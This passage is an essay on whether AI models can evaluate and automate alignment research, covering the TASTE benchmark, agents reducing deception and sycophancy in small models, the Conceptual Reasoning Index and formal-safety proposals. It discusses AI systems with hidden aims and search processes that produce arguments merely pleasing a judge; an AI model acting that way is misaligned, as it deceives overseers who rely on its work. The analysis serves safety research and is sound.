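Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether AI models can tell good safety research proposals from bad ones. A model wrote 135 proposals for experiments, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Pairs of researchers then discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points above the other. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researcher's preference on 60% of the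 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers.

Even 60% may overstate the models' ability. Baig and colleagues plotted 19 models, with scores from about 41% to 60%. If 19 models had guessed on 92 independent pairs, the best would have reached 60% about half the time. Picking the best of many results is also the problem with a specification search, though here the researchers reported every model's result. There is some evidence of real ability, because Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when allowed more reasoning, and it also improved in a second set-up.

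Some of the models' failures had little to do with research. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much credit to proposals that closely answered the question they were written for, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs it affected, a small sample.

The human standard is also weak. Before discussion, researchers agreed with one another on 53% of comparisons, barely above chance. Discussing the proposals and keeping only comparisons made with strong confidence raised agreement to 68%, and requiring a two-point gap helped raise it further. In a discussion of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough time to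 form a considered opinion.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents, scored near chance. A score on 92 pairs has a margin of error of about ten points, so a result somewhat below 50% doesn't mean that a model prefers bad proposals. But the scores give little sign that general progress in AI had improved this kind of judgement by August 2026. *TASTE* covers proposals for experiments, so it is only indirect evidence of how models judge purely conceptual arguments.

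AI agents did far better when a benchmark could score the work. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported on agents that tried to reduce ten failures in small models, including deception and sycophancy. The agents spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods, running them, reading the scores and trying again. The best methods reduced all ten failures, and the gains carried over to a test the agents had never seen.

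On the seven failures for which experienced researchers had submitted ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human idea. Chen and colleagues point out that the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results and that each of the agents' winning scores was the best of roughly 150 attempts, both of which favoured the agents. The accompanying paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), adds that the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

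One would expect the gap between these two studies if the agents' strength is trying many things and keeping what scores well. A conceptual argument has no score, so the same process would have to rely on someone's opinion of it, and would then find arguments that please that person.

### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

Cooper and colleagues think people can judge individual arguments even when they can't agree on the conclusion. They collected short texts that take a position and added critiques of them. Experts then rated each critique on how central the attacked point is, how well the attack succeeds, how clear the critique is, and how much of it is "dead weight" that has nothing to do with the position.

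One example is a formally valid argument that claims to derive a moral conclusion from plain facts. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, from which it follows that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique mistakenly objects that the first premise already contains an "ought", when the premise only reports what she believes. The experts rated this critique at or near 0 out of 1. The successful critique objects to the second premise, which implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do.

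Claude Opus 4 gave the failed critique a score of 0.9, one of the worst errors by a model that is now well out of date. The error is still instructive because a proof checker would accept the argument, and its only flaw was a moral claim that looked like a factual one. A writer could hide a disputed claim inside a definition in an alignment argument in the same way.

Newer models do better. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines an enlarged version of the dataset with two other tests. Scores had risen steadily since late 2024, and the best model in August 2026, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6. The estimated ceiling is about 91 rather than 100 because human ratings are noisy. One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all the arguments, so a high score largely means agreeing with her, though other experts who rated the same arguments mostly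 agreed with her.

The index measures less than its name suggests. According to Epoch AI, the score for judging arguments is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts', multiplied by 100. If experts rate three arguments 0, 0.5 and 1, a model that rates them 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 gets a perfect score, even though it gave 0.4 to an argument the experts rated 0. A model that rates arguments too generously can therefore score as well as a stricter one, which matters if developers want a model to reject bad safety arguments.

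The index also includes a consistency test that doesn't require expert opinion. A model fails if it gives a 10% chance that a system has a hidden aim but a 15% chance that the system has a hidden aim and will act on it. Like Krugman's use of national accounts, the test can show that at least one of a set of claims is false without showing which one. A model could pass even if all its estimates were wrong.

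None of these studies measures mathiness in AI-written alignment arguments. The "dead weight" rating comes closest, since an irrelevant theorem in a critique should raise it, but Cooper and colleagues did not add theorems to see whether raters or models noticed. They could test this by adding a true but irrelevant theorem to some critiques in their existing dataset and comparing the ratings.

### Whether formalising the arguments would help

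In a 2025 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed whether people can safely automate alignment research. He distinguished work that aims to raise a number, ordinary experimental science, and conceptual research, and thought each was harder to evaluate than the one before. He hoped that AI could automate much of the experimental work first, and that the results would make it easier to assess and eventually automate the conceptual work. Chen and colleagues' results support the first step, but the results from *TASTE* are a reason for caution about the second.

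John Wentworth, whose own alignment research is heavily mathematical, is more pessimistic. In another 2025 essay, he argued that the main danger from early powerful AI is "slop", meaning plausible work that doesn't solve the problem. A company would ask its AI how to align a more powerful successor, fail to see a flaw in the answer, and go ahead. He had argued earlier that people can't outsource a problem they don't understand, because they can't tell good work from bad. Asking for equations wouldn't change that, since readers would have to judge whether the equations were about the right thing.

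Advocates of formal guarantees want AI developers to prove safety properties wherever possible. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and many others, describes three components of this approach. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification in that model.

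This approach could work well for a warehouse robot that must stop before it hits anybody, because engineers can describe and measure its speed, its brakes and its distance from a person. It is much harder to write a specification for "does not manipulate people", or a world model that includes the people. The proof would hold for whatever definition the researchers chose, as the theorem about tethered training held for linear models. Dalrymple and his co-authors acknowledge this difficulty and treat the world model and the specification as hard research problems in their own right.

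Formalising a conceptual argument is still often worthwhile because it confines disagreement to a few definitions and premises, which take much less time to read than a long argument in prose. Turner and his critics could say exactly why his theorem doesn't apply to trained networks because the paper stated exactly what the theorem covered. The danger is greatest when a definition is disputed and readers see only the theorem.

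AI models might help improve definitions by looking for cases that don't fit, as mathematicians did for Euler's polyhedron formula. *The Counterexample Game* (2026) tested this on ordinary concepts by having language models repeatedly propose an analysis of a concept, find counterexamples and repair the analysis. People and models agreed to a significant extent on which counterexamples were good, but many rounds of repair made the analyses longer and not necessarily better. Adding exceptions to a definition can handle every known counterexample and still leave it open to new ones.

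### Remedies that carry over

Aydinonat's advice to write out the missing premises is the easiest to apply here, because it requires no data. For instance, an author who uses the power-seeking theorem to make a forecast would have to state that training yields nearly optimal policies, and readers could ask for evidence. Some premises would be testable on existing models, so part of the question would become empirical.

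Leamer's remedy of varying the assumptions works for any argument that ends in a number. Suppose a developer has three arguments that a new system is safe, and each would look convincing 10% of the time if the system were dangerous. If the arguments are independent, all three would look convincing for a dangerous system 0.1% of the time. But if half of each argument's failures come from an assumption that all three share, the figure is about 5%, fifty times higher. Reporting only the first figure would mislead readers even though the multiplication is correct. Bowkis and colleagues consider this kind of overlap one of the main difficulties in judging safety, and expect it to be worse when copies of one model do all the research.

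Economists run placebo tests on cases where they know the effect is zero, and an argument can be tested similarly on a case where the answer is known. In 2024 Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope did this to the argument that a trained system probably hides its aims because most goals compatible with good behaviour in training are bad. They argued that most functions that fit a network's training data do badly on new data, so the same reasoning would predict that networks never generalise. Networks do generalise, so simply counting possibilities is unreliable. Defenders answered that the possibilities should not be counted equally, but they now have to justify the weights.

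Another check, suggested by Novy-Marx and Velikov's experiment, is to ask the model for an equally good argument for the opposite conclusion. If it can produce one, the fact that it produced the first argument is no evidence for that argument's conclusion. Readers would still have to compare the two arguments, and a model may be better at arguing for the more familiar position.

Chen and colleagues required their agents to write a short paper on each method before training, and froze the text so that nobody could revise the explanation after seeing the result. A second AI model rejected any paper that did not match the code. Alignment theorists could fix their definitions before asking a model for a proof, and have someone else compare the theorem with the claim in the abstract. But this comparison is less mechanical than checking a paper against its code, because someone has to judge whether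 the formal definition matches the meaning of the word in the abstract.

Randomised trials and ablations can't answer questions about systems that don't exist yet. The threat to reputation that Romer relied on is also weaker when the author is a model, although the people who publish its work still have reputations to lose. They would need time to read that work. Baig and colleagues' ten researchers, spending ten minutes on each proposal, had trouble agreeing about 135 experiments, and an AI model can write that many arguments in an afternoon.
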